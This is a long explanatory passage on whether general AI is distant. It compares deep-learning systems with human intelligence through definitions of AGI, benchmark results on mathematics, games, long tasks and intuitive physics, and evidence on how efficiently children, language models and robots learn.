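# The gap between deep learning and human intelligence: bodies, touch, the brain and forecasts of general AI

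## What is being compared, and the argument for distant general AI

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually means a machine that could do the whole range of tasks people can do. There is no agreed test for it, and estimates of when it will arrive range from a few years to many decades. Most work towards it now uses deep learning, a way of building software that learns a task from examples. Deep-learning systems already match or beat experts on many tasks of reading, writing, calculation and programming. Robots that use deep learning still often fail at chores a child can do, and neuroscientists cannot yet explain how the brain does either kind of task.

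Some people conclude from this that general AI must be a long way off. They argue that it will need a body, or that scientists will have to understand the brain first. Whether that conclusion follows depends partly on how the machines work and partly on what counts as "general".

### How deep learning works

An artificial neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. Each unit in a layer takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the total through a simple function, such as one that turns every negative number into zero. In symbols, the output is f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), where the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and b is the constant. The weights determine what the network does. A large network has billions of them, and nobody sets them by hand.

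Training sets a network's weights. Engineers start with random values, feed in an example and compare the output with the right answer. A formula turns the difference into a single number, the error. A toy network might have one weight, w, that multiplies its input. If the input is 2, the right answer is 6 and w is 2, the output is 4, and squaring the miss gives an error of 4. Calculus gives the slope of the error as −8, so raising w will lower the error. A training step raises w by a small fraction of the slope's size, say 0.05 × 8 = 0.4. With w at 2.4, the output becomes 4.8 and the error drops to 1.44. Deep learning repeats this step a vast number of times on networks with many layers, using backpropagation, an algorithm that calculates the slope for every weight in one backward pass.

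The training data matter as much as the procedure. Training reduces the network's error on the examples in the data, and engineers then test it on examples they held back. The network tends to do well on new cases that resemble the training data and less well on others. Training usually happens in two stages. Pretraining on a large and varied dataset gives the network broad abilities, and fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller set chosen for a particular use.

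A language model is a deep-learning system trained mainly to predict text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. The usual measure of its error is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave the word that actually came next, so the error is about 1.6 when p is 0.2 and about 0.7 when p is 0.5. To write, the software picks a likely word, adds it to the passage and runs the model again. After this training, developers fine-tune the model on sample answers and by trial and error, rewarding outputs that people prefer or that pass a check. Many models now also accept images and operate other software.

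A language model's weights normally stay fixed once training ends. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of neuroscientists and engineers, describes language models as learning on only two time scales: a long and expensive pretraining, and use, which is fast but does not change the weights. A person who learns a colleague's name on Monday still knows it on Friday, but a language model given the name on Monday can use it on Friday only if it is in the text the model receives that day.

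A robot can run on the same kind of network. Its policy is the function, usually learned, that turns sensor readings and instructions into actions. The inputs might be camera images, the angles of the robot's joints and the sentence "put the cup in the sink". The outputs are motor commands, which the policy issues many times a second. One common way to train a policy is to have a person steer the robot by remote control (teleoperation), record the movements, and adjust the weights until the policy's movements closely match them. Engineers often build the policy on a language model that reads images, which makes it a vision-language-action model. But each movement changes what the robot's sensors pick up next, so a small mistake can leave the robot in a position that its training data never covered.

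### Three gaps

People who say AI falls short of human intelligence may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often taken as evidence for another.

The gap in thinking and learning concerns tasks that involve only taking in and producing information, such as reasoning, planning, remembering and learning a new subject. *unsolved research problems on the road to agi*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a typical list of what is missing: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. Another forum post, *why brains beat ai*, compares AI with the brain, which probably has thousands of information-processing mechanisms that AI lacks and which constantly rewires itself.

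*Towards general embodied intelligence* (2026) uses "embodied" to describe a system with a physical body that allows both sensing and motor control. The gap in physical skill lies in turning sensing into well-timed movement and correcting that movement as it unfolds, which is harder than having a body. Tobi Delbruck, an engineer at ETH Zurich who contributed a statement to the report by Fellous and colleagues, asks why, decades after the first robots, the most capable one a household can buy is a "rather dumb" vacuum cleaner. Matthew Jacobsen, a doctoral student who also contributed, blames the sensors, saying that robots have nothing as good as the touch receptors spread through human skin.

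The gap in scientists' understanding of the brain is separate from any gap in machine performance. One much-cited case is the stomatogastric ganglion, which drives the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. It has thirty-odd neurons, compared with tens of billions in the human brain. Neuroscientists have its full connectome, a map of the neurons and their connections. Yet the laboratory that has studied the circuit for decades cannot fully explain how even some small portions of it work, according to a passage quoted in the forum post *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*.

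These gaps can close separately. Ev Fedorenko, a neuroscientist at MIT, writes in the workshop report that the precise mechanisms of language in the brain have long been hard to study, partly because no animal has language. Engineers built language models without understanding those mechanisms, and her group now studies the models in place of an animal. Conversely, a complete account of how the spinal cord controls a hand would not by itself be enough to build a robot hand.

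### Two definitions of general AI

Under the computer-only definition, general AI is a system that can do all the work a person can do at a computer, at least as well as a person does. Under the all-work definition, it must also do physical work, such as nursing, plumbing, cooking and repairs.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, are close to the computer-only side. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they score it on ten equally weighted areas of ability, including reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage and visual processing. They leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its "actuators or sensors". Their test covers abilities, not jobs, so it is not quite a test of all computer work. They use a separate name,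 "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

Other writers include physical ability in their idea of general AI. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the technology behind robots, sets "physical AGI" as the field's ultimate goal, meaning a system that combines broad understanding with reliable action and solves unfamiliar real-world problems across many domains about as well as capable people do. A 2023 framework called "Levels of AGI" takes a position in between. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the framework treats physical ability as something that makes a system more general but is not a precondition for generality.

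The same system can count as general AI under one definition and not under another. Suppose a system can interview a client by email, design a kitchen, check the plan against the building code and order the cabinets, and can do every other desk job just as well, from tax advice to film editing. On the computer-only definition, this is general AI. But the system cannot wash a greasy pan, which requires finding the handle under other dishes, holding wet metal without dropping it, feeling through the sponge for the burnt patch and pressing harder there. It can write good instructions for washing the pan or hire a cleaner, but it cannot do the washing itself, so it fails the all-work definition.

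Teleoperation is a borderline case, but it belongs with the physical tasks because the work consists of sensing and correcting movement. It is borderline because a person who steers a robot from a desk is, in a sense, working at a computer.

The many definitions of general AI in circulation don't settle what the term covers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models largely drafted under the researchers' direction, collects about eight. The best known, from OpenAI's charter, covers "most economically valuable work". The review points out that this leaves open which tasks qualify and what "most" means. Physical work such as plumbing is economically valuable, so it could count. The review also separates three dates that people tend to confuse: when a capability first exists, when products and workplaces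 widely use it, and when it measurably changes the economy or society. The claim that general AI is far off can be true of the last date and false of the first.

The two definitions do not capture every difference. Christopher Kanan, a computer scientist at the University of Rochester who contributed to the workshop report, would drop the term AGI. He writes that in the 2000s it meant human-like generality, including the ability to learn new tasks and adapt to new situations, but by the 2020s it had come to mean systems that do most economically valuable work. He expects the two goals to require different machines.

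### The four-step argument

The case for distant general AI, with its steps written out, runs as follows:

1. People have abilities that current AI systems lack.
2. General AI requires those abilities.
3. Gaining them requires slow advances in robot hardware, in touch sensing or in neuroscience.
4. So general AI is far off.

Few writers set out the whole chain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, came close in an essay for a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. Their target was demanding: AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, already deployed at scale by 2043. They named ten things that must all happen and gave each a probability, on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened. The list runs from new algorithms (60%), through a way for AI to learn faster than people (40%), running costs below $25 an hour for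 the equivalent of one person (16%), cheap and capable robots (60%) and a massive expansion of chip and power production (46%), to the avoidance of five kinds of derailment, such as war and regulation. The product is

0.60 × 0.40 × 0.16 × 0.60 × 0.46 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.004, or 0.4%.

In this calculation, the brain is a yardstick for how much computing an AGI would need, and robots are a separate step. Removing the robot step while keeping the other figures the same raises the result only to about 0.7%. The two authors concede that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to produce a small number, but they defend their choice of steps.

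More often a writer defends one or two links. In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) argues for something like steps 1 and 2. He lists twenty-three constraints on general intelligence and claims that progress on one does not carry over to the others, so larger models and more data cannot be enough on their own. On step 3, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that today's humanoid robots will not become skilled with their hands, however much money investors put into training them. He is also well known for step 4. In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, he writes that in surveys about human-level AI he usually predicts a wait ten or twenty times longer than the next most pessimistic person does. The forum post on unsolved research problems concludes, without mentioning bodies, that the time until AGI depends on how long each problem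 takes to solve, which is hard to predict.

One can also accept the early steps and reject the last. Kanan, for example, thinks that human-like AI will need some form of embodiment, but still predicts the first genuine examples by the mid-2030s. The word "slow" in step 3 therefore needs separate evidence. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves expected robotics to speed up once AGI existed, which would make the order of events important.

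The definition of general AI matters more for some steps than for others. Step 1 is a claim about present machines, so its truth does not depend on the definition. The definition only affects which of the missing abilities matter.

The definition of general AI matters most at step 2, because it changes what "requires" means. Under the all-work definition, general AI must be able to wash pans, so it requires physical skill by definition. The computer-only definition excludes washing pans, so step 2 holds only if a system cannot learn to think well enough without a body to act with. Fellous and colleagues propose this as a hypothesis. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) argues instead that embodiment is essential to understanding human intelligence, but that the concept of intelligence in general should not depend on any particular body.

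Step 3 also depends on the definition of general AI. Slow progress on robot hands and touch sensors delays all-work general AI directly, but it delays computer-only general AI only if the further claim about bodies and thinking is correct. The conclusion therefore has to use the same definition as the premises. Evidence that household robots are decades away supports the view that all-work general AI is decades away, but it doesn't show when a machine might do every desk job. Agreeing on a definition would not end the dispute over dates, since Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training who use the same data and definition still reach very different conclusions.

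The part of step 3 about neuroscience, however, can apply under either definition. The claim is that engineers cannot produce the missing abilities, whether mental or manual, until someone has explained how the brain produces them. If that is right, building the kitchen designer depends on neuroscience as much as building the dishwasher does.

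## What current systems can and cannot do in thinking tasks

The argument that general AI is distant starts from the claim that people have abilities current AI systems lack. For work that needs no body, most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. No single model leads on all of them. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent scorecard, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. It came eighth on Arena, a website where people vote between answers without knowing which model wrote them. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first there, according to *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), the Chinese technology site IT之家's summary of the weekly vote.

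### Mathematics

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest group. Each problem has a definite answer that a program can check. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* explains that models may search the web and run code because the problems are not public.

When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. GPT-5 Pro later reached 13%, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the set, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI welcomes the "AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the score to 98%.

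A high score on FrontierMath could mean that the answers had leaked into the training data. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has the solutions to 28 of the 48 original Tier 4 problems, while Epoch AI keeps the other 20 to itself. Epoch's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 problems and 55% of the 20. A leak would produce the opposite pattern, although with so few problems the difference could be chance. The comparison does not cover Astra.

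FrontierMath does not test the part of a mathematician's job that involves deciding which questions deserve years of work, and there is no answer key for such decisions.

### Learning the rules of an unknown game

ARC-AGI-3, from the non-profit ARC Prize, consists of abstract turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to try moves, see what happens, guess the goal and then plan how to reach it. One of the games is a maze with guards and moving patrols. ARC Prize tried the games on about 500 members of the public before launch, and people can solve all of them. The test measures both whether a player finishes and how many actions the player needs, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

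The best model scored about 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that shows the model the game and passes back its moves. ARC Prize's Standard harness works the same way for every company's models. Between requests, a model keeps only the notes it chose to write down. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features for managing long sessions, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense the conversation when it grows long.

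Both harnesses ran the same model, so the difference comes mainly from what Astra could carry forward. At the maximum reasoning setting, Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness and 98.6% on the adapter. The gap was wider at the low setting, where it scored 17.5% and 98.0%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had made the same point in July about an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

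Which harness is fairer depends on the question. People remember their last move without writing it down, and ARC Prize's human players had no notepad, so the adapter is closer to how a person plays. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it too. Comparing scores across the two harnesses is misleading. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's own launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% on the adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness.

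With the adapter, Astra also needed fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI in this way. It still does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of the real world lacks.

### Ability and reliability on long tasks

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that AI models can complete. It pays skilled professionals to do tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI systems then attempt the same tasks. For each model, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the time a person needs. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*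 explains that the horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not how long the model works, since models usually finish faster than people.

The curve can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ),

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and k determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added to its chart in May 2026, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, or two working days. Its 80% horizon was a little over three hours, according to a second-hand report, Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*. Putting 16 hours and three hours into the formula gives k ≈ 0.83. If the same curve held at higher success rates, the 90% horizon would be about 70 minutes and the 99% horizon less than four minutes, but these two figures are only illustrative. METR considers measurements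 above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, and says that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

Reliability matters more when a job has several parts. Suppose a project consists of ten three-hour pieces, the model has an 80% chance of completing each one correctly, and nobody catches the mistakes. If the failures are independent, the chance that the whole project succeeds is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

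A model's 50% horizon can combine tasks it always completes with tasks it always fails. METR looked at GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of the shortfall therefore came from particular tasks GPT-5 could not do, and running it again would not have fixed that. The comparison with people also lacks a figure for human reliability, because METR generally bases its human task times on successful attempts.

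METR's figures in hours need careful interpretation. METR compares a model with a new employee or a contractor who does not know the project, and its tasks are tidier than most paid work. In follow-up studies, AI performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. A tenfold increase from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours.

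In desk work, AI systems still trail people most on tasks that a program cannot score. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports METR's newest results, added longer and more open-ended tasks. One task was to design a new test of AI systems for METR's researchers to score. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Performance on coding kept improving exponentially.

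### Scoring models ability by ability

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted a profile of a model's abilities rather than a single number like a time horizon, so they took their list of abilities from the study of human intelligence. They started with Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over decades by giving people many different tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. For example, a person who can repeat long strings of digits usually does well on other short-term memory tests. The theory arranges intelligence in three layers: general ability at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing in the middle, and many narrow abilities at the bottom.

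A total of 100 points would mean AGI. A grader can use any suitable questions, since the definition specifies tasks and not a fixed dataset. Hendrycks and colleagues scored two OpenAI models:

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
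| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5's zero for storing memories reflects its fixed weights. Both models also scored zero out of four for avoiding invented facts. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that strengths can hide these weaknesses through workarounds they call "capability contortions". For example, a model that can read a very long text can keep a record of past work in its input, and a model with a search engine can look up facts it does not reliably recall. The researchers argue that a long input takes too much computation and is too limited to replace memory over weeks of work.

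Adding up the points also hides weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system could reach 90% and still be unable to remember the previous day. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that a severe weakness should count for more than an average allows. One way to do that is to use the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. This would give GPT-5 a total of zero, which seems too harsh for a system with full marks in mathematics. But the result depends heavily on the formula, since adding the same scores gives 57.

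The score also depends on how the abilities are divided. An older version of the theory treats storing and retrieving long-term memories as one broad ability. Merging them, which leaves nine equally weighted abilities, would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to 61%. Human tests may also be less informative about a model. People's scores on related tests tend to go together, but a model may solve the same questions in some other way, so a good score need not imply the abilities that would normally come with it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) acknowledges that the definition draws on a century of work on test construction, but says that adapting the tests to machines and weighting the results are separate choices that need their own justification.

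Hendrycks and colleagues' most contested choice is leaving out the body. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes the older version of the theory as having 16 broad abilities. Five of them concern smell, touch, the sense of one's own movement, the speed of movement and the control of movement. Hendrycks and colleagues drop these five, although they keep a small test of how quickly and accurately a system moves a mouse pointer. If all five were restored with equal weight and GPT-5, which has no body, scored zero on each, its total would fall from 57% to 38%.

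*From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) argues that a measure of thinking can leave out movement, as a decision about scope, without denying its importance. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) instead keeps sensory and motor abilities as a separate category, on the grounds that embodiment is central to human thinking. It says that a system without these abilities does not have the full human range.

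The first position fits the definition of general AI that covers only work done on a computer, and the second fits the definition that covers all work. But the theory counts touch and movement among the broad abilities, so it does not support the line Hendrycks and colleagues draw between mind and body. They chose to leave touch and movement out of what they measure, and that choice does not show that intelligence excludes them.

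### Space and physical events

GPT-5's low score for vision comes partly from spatial reasoning, where it scored zero out of two points in 2025 tests by Hendrycks and colleagues. The puzzles included mental rotation (finding the same shape turned another way) and mental folding (finding the flat pattern that cannot fold into a cube). GPT-5 also scored zero out of one for searching a complicated picture, such as tracing the path through a maze. The scale is coarse, so a zero does not mean that the model never solved such a puzzle.

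Tests of intuitive physics measure whether a system can detect physically impossible events. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is modelled on experiments with infants, who tend to look longer at events that break their expectations. It has 1,416 short, realistic videos made with game software. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path. If a brick is in the way, the ball should bounce off it, and otherwise it should roll straight on. Swapping these endings gives two impossible videos. Because each ending appears in both a possible and an impossible video, a system cannot pass by learning that one kind of movement looks odd.

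The videos cover four principles: objects continue to exist when out of sight, keep their shape, move along unbroken paths, and do not pass through each other. Much of the action happens out of view, so the viewer has to remember what was there. Three people rated each video, and the majority was right 96.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 55.6%, even though Bordes and colleagues reported each language model's best result from several runs. The best-performing system, at 57.5%, was Meta's V-JEPA 2, which learns by predicting how videos continue. V-JEPA 2 does not answer questions, so the researchers compared its prediction error on possible and impossible videos and treated a larger error as surprise.

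Later work has found only modest gains on the same videos. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) looked for knowledge inside the networks that might not show in their output. It trained a small classifier, called a probe, on the numbers inside each network to tell possible videos from impossible ones. Accuracy ranged from roughly 55% to 68%. Some of the networks were small by current standards, with one or two billion weights, and neither study tested the leading language models of late 2026.

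*WorldPhy* (2026) asked models to judge the physical plausibility of robot videos and compared their judgments with 1,400 human ratings. Claude Opus 5.5 agreed with the human rating 48.1% of the time, and ByteDance's Seed2.1 Pro 58.5%. A small Qwen model agreed only 6.8% of the time, while its predecessor agreed 57.1% of the time. The low score is probably due more to answers in the wrong format than to a poor grasp of physics.

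On another video test, reported in *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (2026), V-JEPA 2 scored 73.2% and people scored 74.2%, but they gave different answers to the same questions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, people agreed with each other at 0.91, models with each other at 0.80, and models with people at only 0.48. A model whose average score is close to people's may therefore still fail where people would not expect it to.

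Human predictions are not a perfect standard either. *Foresight at the Event Boundary* (2026) had people predict what would happen next in short clips and compared their answers with real recordings and AI-generated videos. In one clip, a red cube did not move after an impact. 27% of the human predictions matched that outcome, while 40% matched the wrong continuation from two AI systems. A system can therefore agree with people and still get the physics wrong, and a robot would need to get the physics right.

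### How long a list of failures lasts

Several of these gaps look serious, but earlier lists of what AI could not do went out of date quickly. Models could solve almost none of FrontierMath's Tier 4 problems in July 2025 but almost all of them 14 months later. GPT-4 scored zero out of ten for reasoning about new problems, and GPT-5 scored seven. Meta's first V-JEPA scored 98.3% on the original IntPhys test, so Bordes and colleagues built a harder one, on which the same system scored 53.8%. The earlier result was real, but it covered much less than the term "intuitive physics" suggests.

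A model's failure at a task is weak evidence of a lasting limit. The evidence is stronger if several generations of models fail in the same way, and stronger still if someone can explain why the usual methods do not fix the problem. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on storing memories, which their fixed weights could explain. Failures in spatial reasoning and intuitive physics have been tracked for less time, and the people who built the tests changed both the questions and the methods during that period.

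There is no sign that improvement is slowing. METR spent about eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data in 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR put the plausible range at 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It saw no evidence that progress would hit a major obstacle in the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion. METR also says the estimate may exaggerate the real gain because it is based on tasks that are easy to check.

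Sceptics take up that last point. Training by trial and error needs a signal that shows whether an attempt worked. A program can supply it millions of times for code and mathematics, but nobody can easily supply it for choosing a research direction, which may take years to produce results. Benchmarks favour the same kinds of task because their designers also want answers that are easy to mark. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this selects for clear-cut tasks. He cites OpenAI's records of how its staff use AI, in which the 80% horizon on real research work grew far more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied.

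The claim that models have memorised the answers is weak, since results on Epoch's private problems and ARC Prize's unfamiliar games both count against it. The broader claim is that developers mostly train and test models on the same kind of task, so scores overstate how useful the models are. METR's November results fit this well. Newsroom America reports that Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told MIT Technology Review he was not surprised to see models fall short on open-ended tasks. It may still be possible to train models for tasks that take a lot of work to mark. Developers already train models on people's judgments of ordinary answers, but it is unclear how well that works when good judges are scarce and disagree.

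Critics can also go wrong by changing the test after a model passes it. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* makes this complaint about Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who helped write *A Definition of AGI*. When others announced that GPT-6 Astra was AGI, he argued from a different list of ten requirements, several of which Forrester considers closer to superintelligence. Researchers interviewed by the magazine Information Age doubted that any single test could settle whether a system is AGI. A list fixed in advance at least lets people see which failures have been fixed. Hendrycks and colleagues published theirs in October 2025 and thought a score of 100% unlikely within a year.

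## How much experience people, language models and robots learn from

Sample efficiency is how much skill a learner gains from a given amount of experience. Benchmark scores do not measure it, since two learners can reach the same score after very different amounts of practice. It could affect when general AI arrives because an inefficient learner needs a lot of data, and little data exists for some skills, especially physical ones.

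One way to measure learning efficiency is to compare how much experience each learner needs to reach the same score. If a child masters a point of grammar after 50 million words and a model does so after 5 billion, the child is 100 times as efficient at that task. But the comparison depends on what each learner knew beforehand. In a 2024 talk quoted by Columbia Engineering, deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun said that any 17-year-old can learn to drive with 20 hours of practice. By that age, a teenager has spent about 100,000 waking hours seeing, moving and avoiding obstacles, so the 20 hours are closer to fine-tuning than to training from scratch.

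### Words heard and words read

Children can learn a language from fewer than 100 million words, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, while large language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, cite studies in which children process grammar much as adults do by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words. That is some 27,000 words a day, including speech not addressed to the child. Among the Tsimane, a forager-farmer people, adults say very little directly to small children.

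A large training set now holds around 15 trillion tokens (words and word fragments). At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 11 trillion words, or 220,000 times as many as the five-year-old has heard.

This ratio exaggerates the difference in efficiency, because the two learners end up with different skills. The child knows the grammar of one language and a good deal about home life. The model can also write software, explain tax law and translate between dozens of languages. A fairer comparison would give a model only as many words as a child hears and then test both on the same skills.

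The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest that began in 2023, does roughly that. Entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller class. One of the main tests is BLiMP, a set of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in a single grammatical point, such as "the dogs by the gate bark" and "the dogs by the gate barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-BERT, the best of the models that Bazin and colleagues compared, scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people score close to 90%, and the pooled judgment of 20 people scores 96%.

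Most of the text in a giant training set seems unnecessary for learning ordinary grammar. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some entries did about as well on BLiMP, a test of grammar, as a Llama model with 70 billion weights.

Small models do much worse on rarer constructions. To turn "the boy who is crying can swim" into a question, a speaker has to move "can", the verb of the main clause, rather than "is", the first verb in the sentence. Children learn to do this from few examples. In the studies that Bazin and colleagues reviewed, models with child-sized training sets tended to follow the simpler rule of moving the first verb, and one model scored barely above chance on questions whether it was trained on 10 million words or 50 million.

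Small models also pick up little general knowledge. On EWoK, a test of common sense and basic facts about the world, the entries in the third challenge scored below 60%, while guessing would score 50%. Among models trained on 100 million words, no new entry beat the overall score of GPT-BERT, the previous year's winner, although two did among those trained on 10 million. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) added a track in English, Dutch and Chinese for the 2026 round.

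Even BabyLM gives models one advantage over children. A child hears a sentence once, but the 2025 rules let a model go through its training set up to ten times, so a model with 100 million words could read a billion. The organisers of earlier rounds defended repetition by arguing that people remember what they have heard and can keep learning from it. Bazin and colleagues reply that nobody has justified treating this kind of remembering as equivalent to repeated training.

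The content of the training set matters surprisingly little. GPT-2, an older OpenAI design, got the same BLiMP score from 4.3 million words of conversation with children as from 4.3 million words of Wikipedia. Training models on simple sentences before complicated ones has not reliably helped. Bazin and colleagues conclude that children and language models learn grammar by different computations. Children may start with different biases or use information that a transcript leaves out, such as who is speaking.

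Transcripts also leave out what the child is looking at. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a fairly simple network on 61 hours of video and speech from a head-mounted camera worn by one child between the ages of six and 25 months. The network learned to match many everyday words to pictures of the things they name, without any built-in knowledge of language. Matching nouns to pictures is only a small part of language, though. BabyLM's attempts to combine pictures and text have gone badly. No entry in that track beat the organisers' own models in 2024, and the only entry in 2025 scored 26.7 on the vision tests, against 49.7 for the organisers' best model. Charpentier and colleagues suspect that their rules were partly responsible, because entrants had to use ready-made image features.

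### What a four-year-old has seen

LeCun rejects the premise that people learn from less data. In 2026 he told a conference in Paris that all the text on the internet comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, and that a four-year-old has taken in about as much through vision alone, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. The child's total comes from multiplying time awake by the capacity of the optic nerves:

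16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 bytes per second ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes.

The first input is reasonable, since 16,000 hours works out at 11 hours awake a day. The capacity of the optic nerves is less certain. In 2024 LeCun put it at 20 megabytes a second (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), which gave the child 10¹⁵ bytes. A forum post that checked his figures, *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, found an estimate nearer 2 megabytes a second. LeCun's figure for text has since risen from 2 × 10¹³ bytes to 10¹⁴. With both revisions, the child's estimated lead over the language model has gone from fiftyfold to nothing in two years.

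Counting bytes is a poor way to measure experience. At six bytes a word, the 100 million words from which a child learns to talk take up 600 megabytes, which the optic nerves would carry in five minutes of looking at a wall. According to the forum post, the real information content of vision is orders of magnitude below the raw total. LeCun accepts that visual data are highly repetitive but says they are dense with evidence of how the world works. But his research aims to build systems that ignore most visual detail because nobody could predict it, so his total includes a great deal that he thinks a learner should discard.

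Another difficulty for the argument is that children born blind learn to speak and reason without receiving any of these bytes. Vision on this scale therefore cannot be necessary for language or thought. This does not show that text would be enough, because blind children still hear, touch things, move around and get answers from other people.

Machines have far more video to learn from than a young child has seen. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it, according to *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (Goldberg, 2025), which is about 19,000 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake. Either machines still lack a good way to learn from video, which is LeCun's view, or children learn something by acting that they can't learn by watching. LeCun gives a good example of the second possibility in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), where he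 describes eight-month-olds in high chairs throwing toy after toy on the floor and watching each one fall.

### The 100,000-year data gap

Robots need recordings that pair what they sensed with the commands sent to their motors, and books and YouTube don't supply these. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to take in the text and images used to train a large model. The largest robot dataset he knew of in August 2025 held about one year of recordings, a difference he calls the "100,000-year data gap".

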